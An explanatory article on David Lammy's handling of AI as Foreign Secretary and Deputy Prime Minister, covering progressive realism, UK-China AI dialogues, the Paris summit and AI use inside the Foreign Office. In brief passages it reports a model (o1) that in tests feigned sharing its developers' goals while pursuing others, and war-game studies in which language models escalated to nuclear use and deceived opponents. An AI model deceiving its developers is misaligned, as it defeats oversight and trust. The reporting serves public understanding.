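# David Lammy on Artificial Intelligence and International Security

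## Lammy's career and the doctrine of progressive realism before July 2024

David Lammy is a British Labour politician who was Foreign Secretary from 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025 and then Deputy Prime Minister until 20 July 2026. In both posts he treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a question of war, peace and power between states. He had developed his foreign policy doctrine, progressive realism, in opposition, and AI was a small part of it.

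### Career and powers of the office

Lammy, the son of Guyanese immigrants, studied law in London and at Harvard. He won the north London seat of Tottenham at a by-election on 22 June 2000, aged 27, and has held it since. He held junior government posts under Tony Blair and Gordon Brown between 2002 and 2010, first in public health, constitutional affairs and culture, then in innovation, universities and skills from June 2007, and in higher education and intellectual property from October 2008. He spent the next decade on the backbenches, until Keir Starmer made him shadow Justice Secretary in April 2020 and shadow Foreign Secretary in November 2021. In a June 2024 profile, *David Lammy*, the journalist Jason Cowley described him as a former Blairite moderniser who now called himself a communitarian and, on foreign policy, a progressive realist.

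Lammy became Foreign Secretary on 5 July 2024, the day after Labour won the general election. On 5 September 2025 he became Deputy Prime Minister and Justice Secretary (which carries the title of Lord Chancellor), and he gave both of his UN speeches on AI after that move. He lost both posts on 20 July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, removed Starmer's allies, as ABC News (2026) reported in *UK leader Burnham gathers his Cabinet after sweeping away Starmer supporters*.

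A Foreign Secretary runs British diplomacy through the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, or Foreign Office), which had 281 missions abroad in 2024. The Foreign Secretary can also impose sanctions on foreign people and companies, and oversees two intelligence agencies: the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), which runs agents overseas, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and defends British networks. In this post Lammy could negotiate about AI with other states, but domestic AI policy belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also housed the government's testers of advanced AI models. Its Labour head, Peter Kyle, dealt with the big technology companies, and Shearer and Davies recall his early warning that government should show "a sense of humility" towards companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft.

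### AI in 2023: Lammy's first texts and the government's summit

Lammy first set out his foreign policy at length at the London think tank Chatham House on 24 January 2023, at an event called *What is Labour's foreign policy?* (2023). He built the speech on three trends: competition between great powers, "weaponised interdependence", and the fading line between foreign and domestic policy. "Weaponised interdependence" is the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's term for how countries that rely on each other for energy, components or data can use that reliance to coerce, as Russia did with gas. Under this heading, Lammy listed AI among the technologies that risk becoming "tools of authoritarian power". He was concerned there with who controlled the technology rather than what an AI system might do by itself. Hayward (2023), in *What would foreign policy look like in a Labour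 government?*, thought the speech's priorities were close to those of the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, except that Lammy might be able to deliver them.

Two months later, *Britain Reconnected* (Lammy 2023), a pamphlet for the Fabian Society, a left-leaning British think tank, kept the three trends and went a little further on technology. In the chapter on security, Lammy wrote that rapid technological change "poses potentially even existential risks to humanity". This is the strongest sentence about technology in anything he published in opposition, but he did not say which technology he meant or how the harm would come about, and the next sentence is about the climate. He mentioned AI by name twice, first including it among the technologies whose risks "should be addressed multilaterally", in a passage on a proposed security pact with the European Union, and also calling for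 a Foreign Office with more technical knowledge of AI and quantum computing. He also complained that the EU and the United States were using their joint Trade and Technology Council to set the frameworks for future growth without Britain.

The Conservative government gave the subject far more attention that year. On 18 July 2023 James Cleverly, then Foreign Secretary, chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. In his speech, *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*, he said that AI could upset strategic stability, speed up disinformation and help both states and armed groups in a "reckless quest for weapons of mass destruction", though it might also help to stop proliferation. He set out four principles, that AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient, and announced a summit on AI safety for the autumn. In September the Deputy Prime Minister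 devoted Britain's speech to the General Assembly to AI. The full title of *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden's speech to the UN General Assembly* (2023) describes AI as "the biggest transformation the world has known". In two later speeches, Lammy attacked Sunak for not attending that Assembly.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration with the EU which accepted that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident. Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, at the same time. Analysts writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, attributed the delegates' sense of urgency to how fast the technology was advancing. The computing power used to train AI systems had grown by a factor of 55 million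 in ten years, and the next models might need around ten times as much as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

Lammy inherited a position that others had built. Britain had already put AI on the Security Council's agenda and got the United States and China to sign the same text about it. In *Foreign Secretary Speech*, delivered in Singapore in July 2025, Lammy as Foreign Secretary credited British diplomacy with a part in Bletchley.

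### Progressive realism, January to May 2024

The doctrine got its name at the Fabian Society's new year conference in January 2024. In his speech there, *Progressive realism*, Lammy (2024) called the policy progressive because it rested on equality, the rule of law and internationalism, and realist because it aimed at practical progress "with the world as it is, not as we wish it to be". He applied it to Gaza, Russia and the climate, ending each case with a version of the refrain "Realist means. Progressive ends." The speech, given less than three months after the AI summit at Bletchley Park, does not mention AI.

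Lammy took the realism from Ernest Bevin, the former union leader who became Foreign Secretary in 1945, persuaded a sceptical American administration to join NATO and helped convince Clement Attlee that Britain needed its own nuclear weapons. He took the progressive half from Robin Cook, who arrived at the Foreign Office in 1997 promising a foreign policy with "an ethical dimension", brought human rights into everyday diplomacy and made climate change a core concern of the department. Lammy aimed "to put Bevin at the service of Cook", though he thought Bevin was blind to the wrongs of empire and Cook had trouble applying his principles to hard choices such as arms exports.

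Lammy (2024) set out the full argument in *The Case for Progressive Realism*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* on 17 April 2024. He began with assumptions the West had got wrong, above all the belief that trade would spread democracy. The share of world trade that democracies did with one another had fallen from 74 per cent in 1998 to 47 per cent in 2022, and China had become more repressive as its economy opened. He then assessed the distribution of power. China's economy was more than five times the size of Britain's, American attention was moving to Asia, and countries such as India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were making deals with all sides.

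Lammy concluded that Britain should not repeat the interventions in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. He called Cook's warnings against the Iraq war prescient, though he had himself voted for the invasion in 2003 as a junior minister. He also argued that inaction could do harm, because America's failure to enforce its red line on chemical weapons in Syria had emboldened Vladimir Putin. Within these limits, he wanted Britain to use alliances, deterrence and dealings with undemocratic governments to pursue just goals, such as countering climate change, defending democracy and advancing economic development.

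AI appears in three places in the essay. The first is a brief remark about Bevin, in which Lammy wrote that Western countries in Bevin's era did not yet have to work with their rivals on AI and the climate. The remark supports his next point, that realism alone is no longer enough. In the passage on China, he wrote that no group of states could deal with the climate crisis, pandemics or AI without Beijing. The third mention is in a paragraph on technology that is mostly about social media, inequality and populism. In one sentence, he described AI as a source of growth that already helps "bad actors" to suppress freedom, spread misinformation and undermine democratic processes. He ended the paragraph by calling for "global guardrails for technology with the widest possible coalition of countries".

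That paragraph is 108 words long, less than 3 per cent of an essay that *David Lammy's foreign policy for a diminished Britain* (Hayward, 2024) puts at 4,035 words. Lammy had more developed plans for climate: a "clean power alliance" that would work as a reverse OPEC, a network of climate and energy diplomats, and a 2030 target for decarbonising Britain's electricity. His guardrails for AI had no institution behind them, no proposed members and no content. The harms he listed were all cases of people misusing AI. Loss of control, where AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can correct them, does not come up. The idea of a wide coalition was not new either, as Cleverly had told the Security Council nine months earlier that Britain must engage "the widest coalition of international actors".

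In May, Lammy spoke at the Institute for Government, a London think tank that studies how Whitehall works, about the department that would carry out the doctrine. Lammy (2024) gave the Foreign Office five guiding principles: clarity of purpose, grand strategy, technology, openness and excellence. This was the first time he had given technology its own heading, and under it he discussed office work. He said diplomats spent too long compiling biographies and background briefings, and the Foreign Office should "double down on adopting AI" to produce insights and free staff for frontline jobs. He had come from Kyiv that week, where he had seen how much Ukrainian commanders relied on open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material, and he wanted British diplomats to be as good at it. A new College of British Diplomacy would teach AI alongside climate science, and would pay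 for itself partly by charging foreign diplomats for courses.

He spoke only briefly about AI as a danger. He warned that revolutionary technologies might outpace governments' capacity to regulate them, and said the Foreign Office needed serious technology experts if it hoped to change the global debate on technology. But he asked every ambassador to show results on growth, security and the low-carbon transition, not on AI.

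### The objections, and what Lammy said to them

Many critics doubted that Lammy's progressive realism was new. Robert Wright (2024), the American writer who had popularised the phrase years earlier, told readers not to be fooled by Lammy's use of it. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described Lammy's *Foreign Affairs* essay as the fullest guide to Labour's approach, but found that the party's position on Ukraine largely followed the existing consensus. In E-International Relations' *Labour's Embrace of Realism*, an academic commentator identified Lammy's interest in theory as the new element, since earlier Labour programmes had mostly done without theory. Prospect's *The foreign policy path to winning the next election* (2024) reported scepticism in the Foreign Office about yet another slogan.

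The left objected to the doctrine's realism. In the Morning Star's *A new window on the world* (2024), Kenny Coyle wrote of an "apparently innovative outlook". In the version of his articles on MR Online (2024), he pointed to military agreements with Japan, South Korea and the Philippines and urged the left to make the case against the doctrine in the labour and peace movements. Lammy had already answered this sort of criticism in a May interview, Grand Continent's *The Lammy Doctrine, A Conversation With The Shadow Foreign Secretary* (2024). He argued that Bevin was a progressive because he was a realist, and that only tough deterrence made Western Europe safe enough for the post-war welfare state to grow.

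The most damaging attack came from the other direction, in Roussinos (2024), *The fatal flaw in David Lammy's progressive realism*, which accepted Lammy's account of the problem but found his solution empty. Roussinos argued that if American support was becoming unreliable, Britain should hedge against losing it, an idea Lammy would not consider. Lammy noted that middle powers did well by bargaining with every side, but did not ask whether Britain, a middle power, might do the same. Roussinos considered the promise to challenge, compete and cooperate with China "as appropriate" to be pure "Cakeism", Boris Johnson's habit of wanting to have his cake and eat it. Tim Durrant (2024), in *David Lammy has high ambitions for the Foreign Office*, argued more mildly that the May speech was ambitious but left many of the difficult choices for later.

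The Grand Continent interviewers put much the same questions to Lammy. He told them that progressive realism meant "being ready to accept trade offs", but did not name one he would accept. He advised Europeans to "heed the signal, not the noise" on Donald Trump, since every American president of his lifetime had wanted Europe to pay more for its defence, and he said a security pact between Britain and the EU would help. This addressed the cost of defence but not Roussinos's worry about what Britain would do if American help failed to arrive. Lammy also promised a full audit of the relationship with China to find both the dependencies and the areas for joint work, and he pointed out that Britain had less formal dialogue with Beijing than any other G7 country. An audit was a reasonable way to choose, but it put the choice off until after the election.

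AI did not come up in the interview, though it is a good test of the complaint. In January 2023 Lammy had described it as a possible tool of authoritarian power, and by April 2024 he was writing that the world could not manage it without China, the largest authoritarian state. Both may well be true, but a Foreign Secretary who believes both still has to decide which parts of the subject to discuss with Beijing, and his texts from opposition contain no rule for deciding. The only working model of technology cooperation he praised, in both the pamphlet and the interview, was the Trade and Technology Council, whose only members are the United States and the EU. He began to choose in office, when *The Locarno Speech by the Foreign Secretary* (Lammy, 2025) included AI regulation among the subjects for cooperation with China.

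## China, the United States and hybrid threats, July 2024 to September 2025

AI took up little of Lammy's first months as Foreign Secretary. His first set speech, *The Kew Lecture*, given at Kew Gardens in London on 17 September 2024, was about the climate. He called the climate and nature emergency "the most profound and universal source of global disorder" and promised to make it central to everything the Foreign Office did. He announced a Global Clean Power Alliance and new special representatives for climate and nature, but did not mention AI. A commentator at the American Council on Foreign Relations complained that the speech "wasn't about foreign policy" and called Lammy miscast.

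Lammy defended the choice in the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), from 27 November. He told MPs that climate had to come first because it was central to security, and gave migration as an example. Ukraine and the Middle East had taken up much of his time. He asked the committee to judge him by the deals he made, since growth was the government's first mission. His list of deals included a "tech security initiative" with India, which covers AI, telecoms, semiconductors and quantum computing.

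### AI as a subject for cooperation with China

Lammy first raised AI with a rival power on 18 October 2024, when he met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Beijing. The UK Foreign Office's *Readout* of the meeting lists "the safe use of AI" last among a few areas for cooperation, after the green transition and work on development and global health. It then lists disagreements over Chinese supplies to Russia's arms industry, human rights in Xinjiang, and the imprisonment in Hong Kong of the publisher Jimmy Lai, a British national. The readout does not mention cyberattacks; if Lammy raised them in private, the Foreign Office chose not to publish it. The UK Foreign Office (2024) summed up the visit with Lammy's formula from opposition: cooperate, compete and challenge.

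The case for putting AI safety under "cooperate" came from outside government. In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI’s Frontier*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary published on the day of the meeting, Singer (2024) argued that AI safety was one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese security interests matched. His example was o1, a model OpenAI had released the month before. In tests, it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and it sometimes pretended to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. No government wants terrorists to have that help, or its own critical infrastructure to run on a system that deceives its developers. As evidence that Beijing was worried, Singer noted that Wang and the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had both called for measures to prevent loss of control, and that the Communist Party's main economic plan of 2024 tied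 AI safety to national security.

Singer made three proposals, taken from a joint statement by Western and Chinese scientists. Governments should agree how to contact one another and prepare for an AI emergency. They should set levels of risk at which developers would have to stop. And they should pay for independent research into ways of verifying developers' safety tests. He would have excluded other matters from the talks, including any technical exchange that might improve China's own systems. In effect, he proposed discussing dangers that threaten both sides, as long as the discussion does not transfer capability. Lammy's writings in opposition had lacked such a rule for deciding what to discuss.

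Lammy did not adopt the rule in public. In a speech in the Foreign Office's Locarno rooms on 9 January 2025, he said that progressive realism towards China meant "consistency, not oscillation", and listed trade, climate, global health and "AI regulation" as areas for cooperation. He then named matters on which Britain would challenge Beijing, including "an end to cyber-attacks on the UK". "Regulation" was a broader term than October's "safe use", and less suitable. Domestic regulation was another department's job, and it was the area where the two countries had least in common. As Singer had pointed out, Chinese law requires AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values". In a Chatham House comment published on the day of the speech, *As the UK government seeks greater engagement with China, a clearer strategy*, Matthews (2025) argued that meeting Chinese leaders could be useful,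 but only with a clear strategy for managing the risks of covert influence and of economic and technological dependence.

Wang came to London on 13 February 2025 for the tenth UK-China Strategic Dialogue, a month after Lammy had publicly named cyberattacks as a grievance. According to *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025), a report by China's state broadcaster CGTN, the two ministers agreed to work more closely on AI and cybersecurity.

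British and Chinese officials then met in Beijing on 20 May for their first dialogue devoted to AI. It was chaired by Chris Jones, the Foreign Office's director for international science and technology, and Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. The ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists only general results. The two sides would keep in touch on global AI governance, help developing countries build up their own capacity, and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The research organisation Concordia AI noted soon afterwards in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that Britain had published no account of the meeting and that outsiders could not confirm whether the most advanced models had come up. Concordia still saw value in the channel, because the equivalent talks between China and the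 United States might have stalled. It also reported a warning from the Chinese ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far.

The AI dialogue continued after Lammy left the Foreign Office. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reported that Jones and Sun chaired a second round in Beijing in May 2026. Two weeks later, Lammy's successor, Yvette Cooper, met Wang for the next Strategic Dialogue, and AI was again among the areas of cooperation, according to MLex's *China, UK highlight cooperation in trade, AI at Beijing dialogue* (2026). A regular meeting is a real result, and more than Britain had before. But the published accounts of the two AI rounds mostly record an agreement to keep talking, and none of Singer's three proposals appears in them.

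### The China audit

On 24 June 2025 Lammy presented to the House of Commons the results of the China audit he had promised in opposition. In the official text, the UK Foreign Office's *China audit*, he mentioned AI once, as a field in which China had "pursued relentless innovation", along with electric cars and space travel. He mentioned cyberattacks in the passage on threats, alongside espionage and the harassment of Hong Kongers in Britain.

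Lammy had more to offer on technology security. The government would put £600 million into the intelligence services and consult for 12 weeks on how to define the 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, in the National Security and Investment Act, the 2021 law that lets ministers block takeovers. He described China as Britain's second largest research partner, with Chinese co-authors on 11 per cent of British research output, and gave this as a reason for engagement. The audit recommended new dialogues with Beijing on climate, development, global health, science and trade. It did not list AI, although Lammy's officials had held the first AI dialogue with China five weeks before. AI may have counted as science, or as something already under way. Lammy did not mention the AI dialogue, although it was the only AI diplomacy with China that he could have claimed as his own.

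MPs complained mostly about secrecy. Emily Thornberry, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Lammy had promised it in November that he would return to discuss the audit "when the audit is published". As it would not now be published, she asked for a reading room where members could study it. Lammy (2025) replied that much of the work was highly classified and that Britain's closest intelligence partners handled such reviews in the same way. Tom Tugendhat, a former Conservative security minister, said the statement did not contain "a single practical outcome" and called it waffle. Lammy answered that the extra money for intelligence and national cyber capability was a tangible outcome. When the Liberal Democrat Edward Morello asked how Britain could seek closer economic ties with a state that was undermining its economy, Lammy accepted that there was a paradox. He cited the new spending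 and new powers for the National Cyber Security Centre, as well as £1 billion of trade, and said Britain needed both the security measures and the trade.

That is a fair description of the problem, but it does not show how ministers would choose when the two aims conflict. Matthews (2025), in *Is China friend or foe to the UK?*, made this his main objection. He found only three paragraphs on China in the new National Security Strategy and four in the Trade Strategy, with little new in either, and feared that Britain would go on running two contradictory policies, one pursuing growth and the other guarding against threats. He did not accept secrecy as a reason for the lack of detail, since Germany had published a far more detailed strategy and coped with the reaction. In July the Foreign Office minister Catherine West promised Parliament that the government would deliver every action the audit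 had recommended (West, 2025, *China*). Most of the recommendations were secret, so few people outside government could hold it to that promise. The public still does not know which kinds of AI research, investment or software the government thinks too risky to share with China.

### "Technology is power": the Mansion House speech

Lammy had given his fullest account of technology and power twelve days before the audit, in the Foreign Secretary's yearly speech to diplomats and financiers at the Mansion House in the City of London. In *The Foreign Secretary's Mansion House Speech 2025*, Lammy (2025) argued that "technology is power" and compared 2025 with 1925, another time when new industries were shifting the balance between states.

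Lammy's first case was China. He cited BYD's electric car exports as evidence of the country's strength in batteries, the Chang'e-6 moon landing for space, and DeepSeek for AI. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American systems, reportedly at a much lower cost. Lammy said the United States was still the leading technological power, "number one when it comes to biotech, AI and quantum". But he argued that technology was making power "more diffuse", so that a large group of middle-sized states were together "the new great powers". He concluded that Britain should build coalitions with them, issue by issue, and this was what he now meant by progressive realism.

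Lammy cited four pieces of evidence. Britain had won more Nobel prizes in science since 2000 than China, India and Russia combined. South Korea made more advanced semiconductors than China. The United Arab Emirates had reached Mars. The American share of the world's top supercomputers had fallen from a majority in 1997 to barely a third.

These examples work for technology in general, but none is an AI system. The supercomputer figure comes closest, but it counts machines on a public list that leaves out many of the private clusters companies use to train their models. When the research group Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI supercomputers it could trace in 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the total and China about 15 per cent. Model development is similarly concentrated. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions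 in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. DeepSeek, the only AI company Lammy named, is a sign of China catching up with the United States, not of power spreading to South Korea or Britain.

A weaker form of the claim holds up. The leaders in AI depend on middle-sized states for parts they cannot easily replace, such as South Korea's memory chips. DeepSeek also let anyone download its models, so people in any country with the hardware could run and adapt them. This access spreads the use and misuse of AI much faster than it spreads the ability to build the next generation of models. Lammy left out Britain's AI Security Institute, which Singer had described as the blueprint for similar bodies abroad. It would have been a good example of a medium-sized country gaining influence over a technology it does not lead.

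Three weeks later, Matthews drew nearly the opposite lesson from China's rise. He thought the government was still trying to preserve an open, rules-based economy that might not last, and wanted it to plan for a world dominated by China. Lammy's coalitions would be useful in that world too, but they would bargain from a weaker position than "new great powers" suggests.

### JD Vance and the Paris declaration

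Lammy worked hard at his friendship with JD Vance, who became US vice-president in January 2025. Early that month Lammy said that Trump and Vance were "simply right" that Europe should do more for its own defence. At the Mansion House he called Vance "my friend" and quoted him as saying it was ridiculous to think anyone could drive a wedge between the United States and Europe. In August Vance and his family stayed with Lammy at Chevening, the Foreign Secretary's country house in Kent. Chappell (2025), in *The legacy of David Lammy’s “progressive realism”*, a New Statesman review of his record, saw "genuine warmth" between them and defended the effort on the grounds that Labour would get more of what it wanted from Washington by starting on good terms. She criticised him over Gaza and the cuts to foreign aid, and did not mention AI.

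Vance's first major speech abroad, however, was about AI. On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to the Bletchley summit, he attacked "excessive regulation" and warned governments against working with China, the Irish Examiner reported in *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The same day, the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, which committed governments to an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* that 58 countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union. Britain had got the United States and China to back the same text at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

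The government gave several explanations for not signing the declaration. Its first statement, quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, cited concerns about national security and "global governance". The minister responsible for AI told reporters that the text had parts "that we didn't quite agree with". In July a culture minister, Twycross (2025), wrote to a Conservative peer that Britain had agreed with much of the declaration but wanted more practical clarity on global governance. Critics suspected that Britain was following the United States. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, Washington had reportedly objected to the wording before Britain's position was public. Asked about this suspicion, Starmer's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position" and noted that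 Britain had backed separate summit texts on sustainable AI and cybersecurity. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was unpersuaded and titled its response *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025). The official reasons may be true, since the declaration was vague, but the government left room for suspicion by never saying which sentence it objected to.

Lammy does not appear to have commented on Britain's refusal to sign. Peter Kyle's department led on the summit, and Downing Street and other ministers gave the explanations, so neither the decision nor the official reasons should be attributed to Lammy. But relations with China and the United States were part of his own brief. Two days after Vance had told governments to keep away from China, Lammy met Wang in London and agreed to work more closely on AI. Britain, like the United States, had refused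 a text that China signed, but it continued to cooperate with China despite US opposition. This approach can be defended, because private talks between officials commit Britain to less than a public declaration does. Lammy did not make that argument in his Mansion House speech four months later, which discussed both countries at length but did not mention Paris or Vance's views on AI.

### Hybrid threats and Russian disinformation

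Lammy had spoken of Putin's "hybrid playbook" in January, and at the Mansion House he announced a counter-hybrid taskforce to help British diplomats deal with "this murky new age of sabotage and subterfuge". He announced it in one sentence, with no budget, members or start date, and did not say whether it would deal with AI.

Less than three months later he left the Foreign Office. Cooper devoted much of a speech on 9 December 2025 to hybrid threats. In the text, published by the UK Foreign Office as *The Foreign Secretary's Locarno Centenary Speech*, she credited British cyber security, police and intelligence capabilities and growing cooperation between allied governments. She did not mention the taskforce. It may have continued without publicity, but the speech was an obvious occasion to report on its work.

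Cooper said that since October 2024 the government had sanctioned 31 organisations and individuals for their part in Russia's information warfare. That total covers both Lammy's time as Foreign Secretary and her own. The sanctions began under Lammy, who in October 2024 sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind the Doppelgänger network. The network imitates real news sites and floods social media with forged material.

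In her speech, Cooper tied two Russian operations to AI. She said that networks like Doppelgänger spread deepfakes (fabricated video, images or sound) in English, German and French, and that Rybar, an outlet on the messaging service Telegram with affiliates in 28 languages, used "AI driven content" to shape opinion in the Kremlin's favour. Cooper sanctioned Rybar on the day of the speech. She did not say how much of either operation's output was AI-generated, or whether it persuaded more people than material made without AI.

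She did not mention AI in her other examples. Before Moldova's elections that autumn, fake websites had copied real news outlets and attributed invented policies to politicians. Apparent news portals in Africa had carried videos with false claims about the Ukrainian president and his wife. She sanctioned Pravfond, a fund that reportedly pays for pro-Kremlin messages and for the legal defence of convicted Russian assassins, and a Moscow think tank whose leaders have links to a network that produces propaganda about the war. Some of these groups may well use AI, but she offered no evidence that they do. She said automated traffic had overtaken human activity online in 2024, but this is not evidence either, because such traffic includes search engines and other harmless software.

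Lammy's remarks on disinformation as Foreign Secretary were mostly about older media. When MPs told him in November 2024 that Russia Today had taken over a radio frequency the BBC's Arabic service had given up, he cited an extra £32.6 million for the BBC World Service and drew a comparison with the Cold War battle for "hearts and minds". The only AI project he announced against hybrid threats was a defensive scheme with Iceland, launched in Reykjavik in May 2025, to monitor hostile activity in the region's waters and airspace.

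Cooper also went further on Chinese cyberattacks than Lammy had in his public statements. In December she sanctioned two Chinese companies, i-Soon and Integrity Technology Group, for what she called "vast and indiscriminate cyber activities" against Britain and its allies.

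## The plan to use AI inside the Foreign Office, 2025

Lammy spoke at greater length about using AI in diplomacy than about negotiating over AI. He raised the idea in his May 2024 speech at the Institute for Government, turned it into a plan for the whole department once in office, and devoted a speech to it in Singapore in July 2025.

### From Locarno to the City of London

In his Locarno speech of January 2025, Lammy promised to bring AI "into the heart of our work". An upgraded data science team at the core of the department would bring "more empirical rigour to everything that we do". More diplomats could then move from desks in Britain to posts abroad to work on irregular migration and economic growth. He said American colleagues and some Whitehall departments were already using the technology.

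The department had begun adopting AI before Lammy's Locarno speech. In November 2024 the minister Catherine West told Parliament that a new team, FCDO.ai, was leading the work (West (2024), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*). But eighteen days after the speech, West (2025) said that ministers were not using any specific AI tools from the department. By March staff were trying out Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and West thought officials might have used it to draft answers to MPs.

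In a speech to the British Chambers of Commerce that month, *The FCDO means business*, Lammy (2025) described a "hyper-competitive race between nations – and companies" for the benefits of AI, which Britain, the United States and their allies had to win together. He said the world was moving towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that international rules would have to adapt quickly, though he did not say which rules. His practical measures were a Geopolitical Impact Unit to swap analysis with companies and an offer to send diplomats on placements to some of Britain's largest firms.

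The large accounting firms became involved through a "buddy scheme". City AM, a London business newspaper, reported that diplomats met KPMG, EY and others to discuss how AI could help growth and security. The department's head of strategy led the session with a former diplomat who now ran public sector strategy at the consultancy Accenture. Such firms can tell diplomats what their clients are buying. But they have also invested billions in AI services that they hope to sell to governments and others, so they are not neutral advisers on how much AI a ministry needs.

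### The argument of the Singapore speech

Lammy began with his host country, Singapore. It had set up a National Computerisation Committee in 1981, then launched a "Smart Nation" programme in 2014 and a national AI strategy in 2019. He said it had got ahead by building technical expertise inside government, not by "throwing money at the private sector and hoping for the best", and he wanted Britain to learn from that.

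Lammy argued that AI would bring a "paradigm shift in the distribution and exercise of power". It would change how states gain influence, how threats emerge and how countries defend themselves, yet in his experience foreign ministers rarely discussed it. He also argued that his own department's briefings, memos and long debates over drafting had changed little in fifty years and were too slow for modern statecraft.

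The smaller claim is plausible, but it does not follow from the larger one. If AI shifts power between states, it will probably do so mainly through armies, economies and the companies that own the best models, and a faster foreign ministry controls none of these. Quicker paperwork also gives a country no advantage when its rivals can buy similar software. Lammy used the larger claim to make the smaller one seem urgent, without explaining how they connect.

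Lammy asked his audience to imagine an AI unit at the heart of a foreign ministry. It would look for patterns in military movements, energy flows and online narratives, and model how a diplomatic crisis in one region might affect others. It would also "red-team" the ministry's own response, attacking it to find weak points before an adversary did, and flag risks that human analysts might miss. Lammy said diplomacy needed "machine speed and a human touch". He conceded that AI would "not solve foreign policy", nor would it remove risk or replace careful judgement and trust between people.

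A ministry could check some of this work more easily than the rest. It can compare warnings with later events. Officials can judge each objection that red-teaming raises, so the exercise is useful even if only one of several objections reveals a real weakness. Modelling the effects of a policy is much harder to check, because a ministry sees only the results of the policy it chose. Lammy did not separate these tasks or say who would decide when the unit's forecast contradicted an ambassador.

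### The three examples

Lammy said these capabilities were "not science fiction" and that others were already using them. His first example was "the United States' DARPA and KAIROS projects", which he said simulate political developments and anticipate escalation. DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency, and KAIROS is a programme it announced in 2019. KAIROS researchers worked on software that picks out events in text, images and video and matches them to typical sequences, so that an analyst who has seen the early steps can guess the later ones. This is relevant to early warning, but KAIROS was a research programme, and recognising a familiar sequence of events is different from simulating the effects of a change in government policy.

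Lammy's second example was "Estonia's STRATCOM Centre", which he said detects disinformation in real time. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, usually called StratCom, is in Riga, Latvia. The NATO centre in Estonia works on cyber defence. Lammy may have meant the Estonian government's own strategic communications staff, but he more likely confused the two neighbouring countries.

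His third example was Singapore's trade ministry, which he said uses predictive analytics to flag supply chain risks. He named no system and gave no results, though his audience in Singapore was well placed to notice a mistake. Forecasting shortages from trade data is a fairly ordinary use of statistics. Only the first example, as Lammy described it, involved simulation.

### Language models in simulated crises

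Researchers have tested what language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and Copilot, recommend in invented crises. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

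This result is awkward for a British ministry because two departments could ask different models about the same crisis and get different advice, and either model might overstate Britain's willingness to use force.

Kenneth Payne (2026), a strategist at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. The models reasoned in detail about what their opponents believed and tried to deceive them. Payne concluded that such simulation could be a powerful tool for analysts, provided they calibrate it against how people are known to reason.

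Neither study tests Lammy's proposal directly. Both measured what models do or advise when put in charge, whereas his unit would forecast the behaviour of human governments and leave the decisions to people. A model that uses nuclear weapons in a game might still predict a real foreign minister's behaviour quite well. But in a simulation built from language models, the models have to play the other side, so their own tendencies would affect the forecast. Such a unit would need to run several models on past crises and compare the results with what governments did, but Lammy did not mention any testing.

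### What the department built

By 2026 the department had put AI to more modest uses. In September 2025 its new minister Seema Malhotra listed translation, document classification and data analysis (Malhotra (2025), in *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*). The largest change was Copilot. In its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), the FCDO reported that 16,000 staff regularly used the chat version, which was nearly as many people as it employed. The department cited "strong evidence of real productivity gains" but gave no figure.

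A team called AI Catalyst was developing more specialised tools. One, Submit.ai, checks advice to ministers for clarity, completeness and compliance with the rules. Another, First Drafts, "generates analytical policy products". In April 2026, three months before the department published that description, Malhotra (2026) told Parliament that officials did not use AI to draft policy advice. Both statements can be true if First Drafts was still in development, or if an analytical paper does not count as advice, though that distinction is thin because ministers base decisions on analysis too.

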